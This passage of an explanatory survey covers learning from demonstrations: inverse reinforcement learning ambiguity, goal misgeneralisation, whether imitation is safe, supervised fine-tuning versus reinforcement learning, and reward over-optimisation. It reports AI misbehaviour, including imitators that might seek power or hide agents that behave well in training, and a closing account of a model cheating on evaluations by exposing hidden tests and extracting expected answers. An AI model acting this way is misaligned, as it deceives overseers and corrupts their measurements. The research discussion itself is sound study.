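With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions there are and whatever correct answers the demonstrator chooses. Joshi and colleagues show that without the doubling, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules. For some lists of a million rules, the learner would make at least 499,999 mistakes.

To answer new questions, the learner picks a random point in its training and uses the weights it had then. With m examples from a demonstrator who is always correct, and allowing for a probability δ of failure, its error rate is at most

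(16 log₂ |R| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / m

With a million possible rules, about 41,000 examples are enough to bring the error rate down to 1%, with a 1% chance of failure. This figure doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. If the learner may give k answers and only one has to be correct, a modified version makes at most log₍ₖ₊₁₎ |R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of rules. With a million rules and three answers, that is at most nine mistakes.

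Many candidate rules may remain when learning ends. The learner doesn't have to choose between them, because the guarantee covers every rule that accepts all the demonstrations, including the true one. Joshi and colleagues treat inferring the demonstrator's reward as a separate, harder task. They also argue that people who fine-tune a language model on example answers mostly want one good answer per question, so matching the distribution of the examples may be harder than necessary. This argument is less convincing when people want variety, because a generator that always gave the same good answer to a question would earn full reward.

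### Where the assumptions may fail

All these results assume that the true rule is on a list the learner already has. This is a weak restriction in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result, where the list only has to be countable and could include every set that a program with a given memory limit can recognise. But Joshi and colleagues' bound grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and that logarithm is large if the rules are the possible settings of a neural network. For a network the size of SmartGD's discriminator, with 32 bits per parameter, an error rate of 1% would require about 59 billion examples. A direct implementation would also have to store a separate weight for every possible setting of the network, which no computer could do. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version to future work.

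The results in the limit also set no bound on how many examples a generator may need. Kalavasis and colleagues partly address this limitation for examples drawn at random. They show that for any countable list of possible rules, some generator's probability of error after n examples is at most Ce^(−cn), which falls exponentially as n grows. But C and c depend on the unknown source of the examples, so nobody can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

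The assumption that every example is correct may be the hardest to accept. If the adversary in the example with multiples showed the number 7 by mistake, the algorithm would permanently drop the multiples of 4. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) studies generators that have to cope with such errors. Joshi and colleagues have a version of their learner that reduces a rule's weight instead of dropping it. This version only aims to do about as well as the demonstrator, and the number of examples it needs can grow with the square of the required accuracy, so ten times the accuracy may take 100 times as many examples.

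Drawings chosen by people fit this model poorly, even if nobody makes a mistake. People often prefer different drawings of the same graph, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the examples may not come from a single set of correct drawings.

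## Why examples do not settle the values behind them

Someone who wants more drawings like their favourites may never need to know why they liked them. But a machine that has to choose for them in situations the examples don't cover must work out what they value, and choices reveal this less clearly than one might expect.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe it as a way to model another agent's preferences. The learner is given the situations that can arise, the actions available in each and what those actions lead to. It is also given the demonstrator's policy, the rule for which action they take in each situation, or at least a sample of their actions.

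Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) for demonstrators who always act optimally. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the best actions unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

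Other ambiguities have consequences. Suppose a woman cycles to work along a canal instead of the main road. The canal path is quiet and flat, and she may like it for either reason. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the zero reward but doesn't show whether she values quiet or flatness. We would learn more by watching her choose between a quiet, hilly lane and a flat, busy street. An observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching her in enough different settings, provided the cyclist always takes the route that suits her best.

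### A planner and a reward

People don't always do what suits them best, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour has two sources: a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness.
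2. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).
3. For every possible reward, some planner turns it into exactly this policy.
4. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward.
5. Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't help, because several absurd pairs are among the simplest and the sensible one probably isn't.

The proof that a suitable planner always exists takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

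Suppose Anna, who says she is trying to eat less sugar, takes cake from a tray that also holds fruit. The first three rows below are pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any behaviour. The last row is closer to what Anna might say.

| Planner | Reward | Was the cake a mistake? | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake 1, fruit 0 | No | Cake |
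| Takes the option with the lowest reward | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Yes | Fruit |
| Takes cake whatever the reward | Cake 0, fruit 0 | No | Either |
| Gives in to temptation | Cake 0, fruit 1 | Yes | Fruit |

All four pairs predict that Anna takes the cake. If we extend each pair to cover the rest of her behaviour, they will agree about that too, so no further observation can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann make this explicit by assuming that the observer already knows the entire policy.

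The second row is the first with two minus signs added. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A perfect planner with one reward therefore behaves identically to a perfectly perverse planner with the reverse reward. The second and fourth rows match on cake, but when applied to Anna's whole life, the second implies that she wants the opposite of nearly everything she does.

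A helper that must act without knowing the reward risks a large loss. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the helper brings cake and Anna values cake at −1 and fruit at 1, she loses 2 points, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin to choose limits the average loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a machine does, it loses at least half of the worst possible amount under some reward.

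### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves fit any set of measurements, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether preferring simplicity also works for values. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

A short program can recover the behaviour from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A short program can also build each of the three absurd pairs from the behaviour, for example by combining a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward with a reward of zero. The absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be.

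A sensible pair has to contain more information than an absurd one, because it must record which of Anna's choices were lapses and how serious each one was, and her behaviour doesn't include that. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a sensible pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable than an absurd one. Evidence can never make up the difference, since both pairs predict the same actions.

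Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are complex but do not prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When given the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one choice.

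The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Reversed rewards would remain a problem even if sensible pairs turned out to be simple, because adding or removing two minus signs changes a program's length by only a few bits. A ten-bit difference would still make the shorter pair about a thousand times more probable under the simplicity prior, so the prior might favour one of the two pairs, but the theorem gives no reason to think it would favour the right one.

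### Assumptions and richer data

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner. A common choice is noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Brown and colleagues write the probability of action a in state s as

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action a, the sum runs over all the available actions b, and β measures how reliably they choose well. If Anna takes cake on 80% of afternoons, β times the difference in value between cake and fruit is ln 4, or about 1.39. We can't tell a strong preference with careless choices from a weak preference with careful ones. The formula does settle which option she prefers, but only because β can't be negative. Allowing negative values would bring the reversed reward back.

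If the assumption is wrong, more data makes the answer worse. Suppose Anna prefers fruit, but the cake is always nearer and she usually takes whatever is nearer. If she takes cake on 80 of 100 afternoons, the formula makes a preference for cake more than 10³⁶ times as likely as an equally strong preference for fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of the same kind mislead this method.

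When the planner is known, we can calculate how much ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study demonstrators who also get a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which leads to an exponential formula like the one above. The rewards that fit a given policy are then

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × average of V(s′)

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and V can be any function that assigns a number to each state. In a problem with ten states and four actions in each, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy fixes 30 of them and leaves ten free, one per state. Cao and colleagues show that watching the same demonstrator in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

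Asking people to compare outcomes removes much of the planning from the problem. Anna may be unable to resist cake in the afternoon but still be able to say in the morning which of two weeks of meals she would rather have had. Comparisons also require less computation. A program testing a candidate reward against demonstrations has to work out the best behaviour under that reward, but with a comparison it only has to add up the reward in each of two finished attempts. This let Brown and colleagues generate 100,000 plausible rewards in five minutes on a laptop.

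Answering a question is still behaviour, and a person who always reported the opposite of their preferences would give the same answers as someone with the opposite preferences. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is a much weaker assumption than that people are rational in everything they do, but their answers can still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

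Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative" for assumptions about what someone ought to have done, which no observation can supply. Since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a small set of them would be enough to infer the rest from data.

### When the ambiguity matters

A learner can sometimes do well under the true reward without discovering what it is. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. A driver's reward might depend on minutes spent, lane changes and hard braking, with weights that nobody knows. If wₖ is the weight of feature k and μₖ is its average total over a journey, then

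|demonstrator's reward − learner's reward| ≤ Σ |wₖ| × |μₖ(demonstrator) − μₖ(learner)|

If the learner matches each of the driver's totals to within 0.1 and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, its reward is within 0.1 of the driver's, whichever features the driver cares about. The learner therefore doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity to score nearly the same as the driver.

This protection ends when the learner can no longer match all the features at once. If the fastest route also has the least braking in every example, a learner that optimizes only for speed will match the driver perfectly until roadworks make the fastest route the one with the most braking.

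The best-known experiment of this type used an explicit reward instead of examples, but the ambiguity was the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. Reaching the coin and running to the end therefore earned the same reward, and more levels like these could not have distinguished the two goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

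This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer, which suggests that a few well-chosen examples can help more than many similar ones. But this approach only helps when someone already suspects which two goals the training does not distinguish.

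Later in 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues found more cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*, including one that involved copying. An agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to follow another player who knew the order. When the researchers replaced that player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and collected penalties.

### Is it safer just to imitate?

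In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano removes the practical obstacles to inferring what a person wants. He imagines a computer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano argues that better predictions don't help, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts their mistakes, so acting on it produces exact mimicry. To do better than the person, a machine needs a second model that identifies which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and predictive accuracy can't be used to train it. Christiano calls this model of errors "the main affair". He thinks simple versions are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing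 a city.

An imitator avoids the difficulty because it never has to separate values from mistakes. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano acknowledges that imitation has a real advantage, because we can be confident that a machine that imitates you won't scheme to take over the world unless you would do so in its place. He objects that machines can't match people exactly, so it isn't clear what they should do instead. In one of his examples, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who builds a neat tower 95% of the time and knocks the blocks over the other 5%, but the robot is too clumsy to build a neat tower. If its training mainly penalises results that the person never produces, as adversarial training tends to, the robot scores better by knocking the blocks over every time than by building a crooked tower.

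In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that imitation suits very powerful systems, which can copy people successfully. Weaker systems could be trained on the user's approval instead, since they are unlikely to fool the user. Real systems are likely to be strong in some respects and weak in others, so he looks for a way to combine imitation with approval-based training.

David Krueger raised a different worry in 2019, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn some kind of planning process when it imitates them, but probably not exactly the right one. For instance, a person might plan over a limited period while the imitator learns to plan without a time limit. The imitator could then seek power as a means to its ends.

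For example, a shopkeeper who plans one week ahead would place the same orders for fresh fish as one who plans a year ahead, because fish doesn't keep. An imitator trained on those orders could learn either rule without making an error, and the difference would only appear if it managed something that lasts, such as the shop's savings. Krueger himself gave reasons for doubt, including that small errors in imitation might be fairly harmless and that developers could choose models that don't learn to plan. He said he was very uncertain how important the issue is.

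Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation learning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument.

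Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments for that prediction, including Krueger's, which they restate as the claim that acting optimally is a simpler idea than acting as a human would. They reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. No human has planned so thoroughly as to take over the world just to be sure of succeeding, so the data also contradict the idea that people plan optimally in that sense. This reply is more convincing for an imitator trained on a wide range of human behaviour than for one trained only on fish orders, though the fish-order imitator also has less opportunity to do harm.

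Krueger answers this kind of reply by arguing that a neural network might discover planning in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and that it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter consider only the end of the learning process, when they expect an advanced algorithm to make any small correction that improves its predictions. Researchers could investigate whether there is a dangerous period before then by running experiments on networks during training.

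A reply in the discussion of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests using a discriminator as a safeguard. If the human never takes over the laboratory by force when able to, even a fairly simple discriminator should detect an imitator that does. Krueger answered that he didn't expect imitation that good in the near future and was concerned about systems people might build before then.

Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator containing a hidden agent that has its own goals and behaves well in training so that it can act on them later. The network would then need one part that predicts what a human would do and another that decides whether to pass the prediction on. During training, a fixed connection could do the second part's job equally well, so they expect training to repurpose or remove that part. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

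Cohen and Hutter's simple argument also has a gap. Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so no example shows what a person would do with it, and an imitator that had such control would be far outside its training data. Cohen and Hutter can answer that an imitator is unlikely to gain that control, because the steps towards it would already be unlike human behaviour. Their conclusion also covers only extinction. Many people have wanted to rule over others, and a faithful imitation of one of them would reproduce that desire.

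An imitator can have a stronger guarantee if it can ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% to a manager approving an order, and the only alternative is refusing it. The learner approves the order 70% of the time, refuses it 10% of the time and asks the manager the remaining 20% of the time.

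If one of the models is accurate, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action in a given situation. Cohen and colleagues show that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the learner in charge has an upper bound, and that the requests for help quickly become rarer. Like the guarantees for generators, this one requires the true demonstrator to be among the models the learner considers.

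All of these arguments concern systems that only imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, describes the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents whose training keeps them close to a purely predictive model. A proof that pure imitators are safe would therefore not automatically apply to these language models.

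## Imitation compared with optimising an explicit objective

Language models allow a direct comparison of imitation with explicit optimisation, because developers use both, often on the same model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers by learning to predict their text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results about which method generalises better, and much of the conflict comes from differences in the examples used for fine-tuning.

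### The two objectives

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two objectives:

supervised fine-tuning: minimise the average of −log π(y|x), where y comes from the examples

reinforcement learning: maximise the average of r(x, y), where y comes from the model

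Here r(x, y) is the reward for the answer. To improve its objective, each method moves the model's parameters along the average of

supervised fine-tuning: ∇ log π(y|x)

reinforcement learning: r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

An imitation step looks almost the same as a reinforcement learning step. But reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and weights each one by its reward, while imitation trains it on example answers that all have a weight of one.

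Suppose a model earns one point only for reproducing the example answer word for word. Its average reward is then the probability it assigns to the example, whereas supervised fine-tuning maximises the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm makes raising one example's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% count as much as raising another's from 40% to 80%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, suspect that this emphasis on improbable examples makes fine-tuned models overfit. They cancel it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability.

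They tested the change on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, using 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after reweighted fine-tuning. The training used no reward or criterion, so the shape of the imitation loss may account for part of the improvement that people attribute to reinforcement learning. However, the reweighted model learns little from examples to which it assigns low probability, and some of those may be the most useful for training.

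### A penalty for leaving the imitator

Developers often start reinforcement learning from an imitator, π₀, and charge the model for moving away from it. They maximise

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀)

where KL is the divergence used earlier for comparing distributions and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the fact that this problem has an exact solution, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) writes as

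π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π\*, multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to one. To check this, we can rewrite the objective for a question x as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

Suppose the imitator answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

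| β | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 97% |

Two correct answers have the same reward, so if the imitator gave one three times as often as the other, the new model does too. Qualities the reward ignores, such as a clear style, therefore change only to the extent that they correlate with correctness. The new model still gives zero probability to any answer the imitator would never give.

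Lowering the sampling temperature is the special case where the reward is the logarithm of the imitator's own probability. The solution is then π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled, which is the distribution a lower temperature produces.

In practice, training only approximates this solution. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) notes that Z(x) is generally hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer.

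### Learning from one's own attempts

An imitator is trained only on situations that its demonstrator reached. If it makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that no example covers and make more mistakes. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) recounts Ross and Bagnell's classic result that an imitator that errs with probability ε at each step can lose up to about H²ε over H steps. If an expert can correct the imitator's own attempts, the maximum loss falls to about μHε, where μ is small when mistakes are easy to recover from. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the maximum losses are about 10 and 0.1μ.

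This argument is weaker for language models than it looks. Zhang, Gai and colleagues point to a later proof that, in the worst case, imitation by maximum likelihood needs no more examples than methods that use expert corrections, provided the network can represent the demonstrator. A language model also can't delete a token it has written, so it may be unable to recover from a mistake, although a model that reasons at length can notice one and correct it later.

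Reinforcement learning can also use failures. In a common version, the model answers each question several times and training weights each answer by

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get a weight of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the wrong answers less likely. A model trained only to imitate the two correct answers would learn nothing from the other six. But if all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

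### Judging an answer and producing one

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to explain why reinforcement learning helps. It starts from a puzzle about preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a record of which one people preferred. A developer can fit the generator to these pairs directly. The usual alternative is to fit a reward model to the pairs first, then train the generator on its own outputs, scored by the reward model.

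The second stage shouldn't add anything, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and no person looks at the generator's new outputs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same generator if the generators and the reward models can express the same set of scoring functions and both methods optimise perfectly.

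In practice the two-stage route works better. Models from the Pythia family were trained to write summaries by both routes, using the same starting model, preference pairs and optimisation method. For the two-stage route, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same when the models were trained on smaller fractions of the data.

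They then looked for the cause. These are four explanations that they found insufficient:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage route stays closer to the starting model | Both routes used the same penalty | The gap was still there |
| Extra outputs make the optimisation easier | They nearly tripled the number of training examples in the second stage | Almost no improvement |
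| Reward models make better use of varied data | They took all the summaries in the training pairs from one model | The second stage still helped |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs | They tested the judges on familiar outputs too | Reward models were already better there, which itself needs explaining |

Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If the rule for judging is simple, a network can learn it from fewer pairs than it would need to learn to write well. The second stage then searches only among generators that do well under a simple rule, while direct fitting has to search among all generators. This approach uses more computation to make up for some of the missing data. Reward models much smaller than the generator picked out good summaries about as well as full-sized ones, which is consistent with judging being the simpler task.

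If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than producing. Two experiments tested this. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and the second stage added at most about one point. In the other, the judge was replaced with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary, and the second stage added nothing. To judge by ROUGE-L, a network would need the human summary, and a network that had it could simply write it out.

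The explanation predicts both results, but neither is conclusive. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement under any theory. The ROUGE-L test did leave some room, since further direct training raised the score slightly, but the reward model may just have been bad at predicting summaries it wasn't given. The explanation also implies that the gap should close with enough data, and it hasn't closed at any size tested.

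The puzzle arises only when the reward model learns from the same data as the generator. A program that checks a proof or counts edge crossings adds information that the examples lack, so it's less surprising that SmartGD did better with a crossing count than without one.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) claims that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. In one test, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 during testing. The model trained by reinforcement learning adapted to the new rule, and the one trained by supervised fine-tuning did not.

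Experiments with robots gave a similar result. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier study in which reinforcement learning succeeded about 75% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 55% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also did better in familiar conditions, by 94% to 78%, so part of the difference was due to greater skill at the task. A repeat of the reinforcement-learning training in the 2026 paper produced figures close to those of the earlier study.

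Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to the wording of the training questions. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the Sokoban training examples, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the fine-tuned model was told to use numbers instead, and it solved none of the puzzles. When the researchers kept the new instructions but accepted the old words as answers, it solved 93%. The model had learned to solve the puzzles but ignored the instructions, because they had never varied in training.

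These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban:

| Training | Original commands | Numbered commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| The same, with varied command words | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning, with varied command words | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Changing the command words in the examples fixed the problem with instructions, and showing the reasoning behind each move helped with harder puzzles. The comparison is somewhat biased towards fine-tuning because the reinforcement-learning runs were weak. A second model, from the Llama family, solved only 43% of the original puzzles after reinforcement learning, but 99% after fine-tuning on reasoning. The reasoning examples also came from a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the puzzles by reinforcement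 learning, and they discarded its wrong answers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had received comparable amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem.

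Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the example set in steps. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, performed nearly as well. They then added about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. They suggest that many of the wrong answers contained useful steps. The best mixture, with 90% of its answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, beat reinforcement learning.

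Some of the differences between these models may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on single answers from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would do better, so the model probably failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

The length of training also matters, though the evidence on it conflicts. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked a Llama model's success rate on the card game with changed face cards. It peaked at 17.5% early in fine-tuning, fell to 9.0% as fine-tuning continued, and rose to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restored an ability that fine-tuning had damaged. Reinforcement learning could no longer restore this ability after very long fine-tuning.

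In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. On several other subjects, the model got worse at first but ended up better than it started. After eight passes through the examples, its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Long reasoning takes longer to learn than the card game's short answers, which may explain the difference. Researchers who stopped after one pass could easily have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't generalise.

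The quality of the examples also made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues trained on poorer solutions, the science score fell to 38.4%, below its starting value. They note that Wu and colleagues had trained on solutions of uneven quality, so the reweighted loss may have helped partly by ignoring bad ones. Ren and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, so their results show that imitation can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

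Their models also became more likely to answer harmful requests, although the examples were all mathematics. The models' reasoning included justifications for answering, for instance that the answer was for educational purposes. The loss had no term for refusing such requests, and none of the examples showed a refusal.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning under the conditions most favourable to imitation. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's answers. The copy matched its teacher on an arithmetic puzzle and on mathematics problems, and needed far fewer samples than reinforcement learning had. A small model that imitated the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fell well short of it.

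So the original claim is too strong. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still finds an advantage for reinforcement learning when a task combines familiar parts in new ways, because fine-tuned models copy the combinations that were common in training. In the studies by Lin, by Hou and by Zhang and Gai, the best imitators learned largely from models that reinforcement learning had already improved. Their examples therefore gave them the benefit of a reward that somebody still had to write and optimise.

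### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward is usually a proxy, and optimising it also affects whatever its author left out. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, the number of crossings is a fair guide to the quality of ordinary drawings, but it becomes a poor one once a program searches for drawings with few crossings, because the search also finds drawings that avoid crossings in ways no reader would want.

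Suppose a generator makes three kinds of drawing. A drawing's proxy score is higher when it has fewer crossings, and its true quality is how well people can read it.

| Kind of drawing | Share of outputs | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Clear | 29% | 8 | 9 |
| Edges bundled on top of one another | 1% | 10 | 0 |

If we generate n drawings and keep the one with the highest proxy score, we get a bundled drawing whenever there is at least one among the n, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. We get an ordinary one only if all n are ordinary, with probability 0.7ⁿ. The averages are:

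| Drawings to choose from | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

Selecting from up to eight drawings improves both the proxy score and the quality of the drawings. With more than eight, the proxy score keeps rising while the drawings get worse, so somebody who looked only at the proxy would miss the decline. Checking a few ordinary outputs beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because only one drawing in a hundred is bundled.

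The same thing happens with learned rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every output would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They then trained generators against other reward models and tracked the gold reward. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it, the curve for reinforcement learning is

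gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its data. The gold reward rises at first, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. It is back at its starting level when d is e times as large, or when the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Better reward models can move the peak further out, but the formula always has one.

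The curve is several years old, and a gold model only simulates a person's judgements. The later study found the same shape when it trained generators directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model to exploit, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

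METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides more recent evidence from a widely used type of model rather than a simulation. In June 2026, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks used to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

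The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

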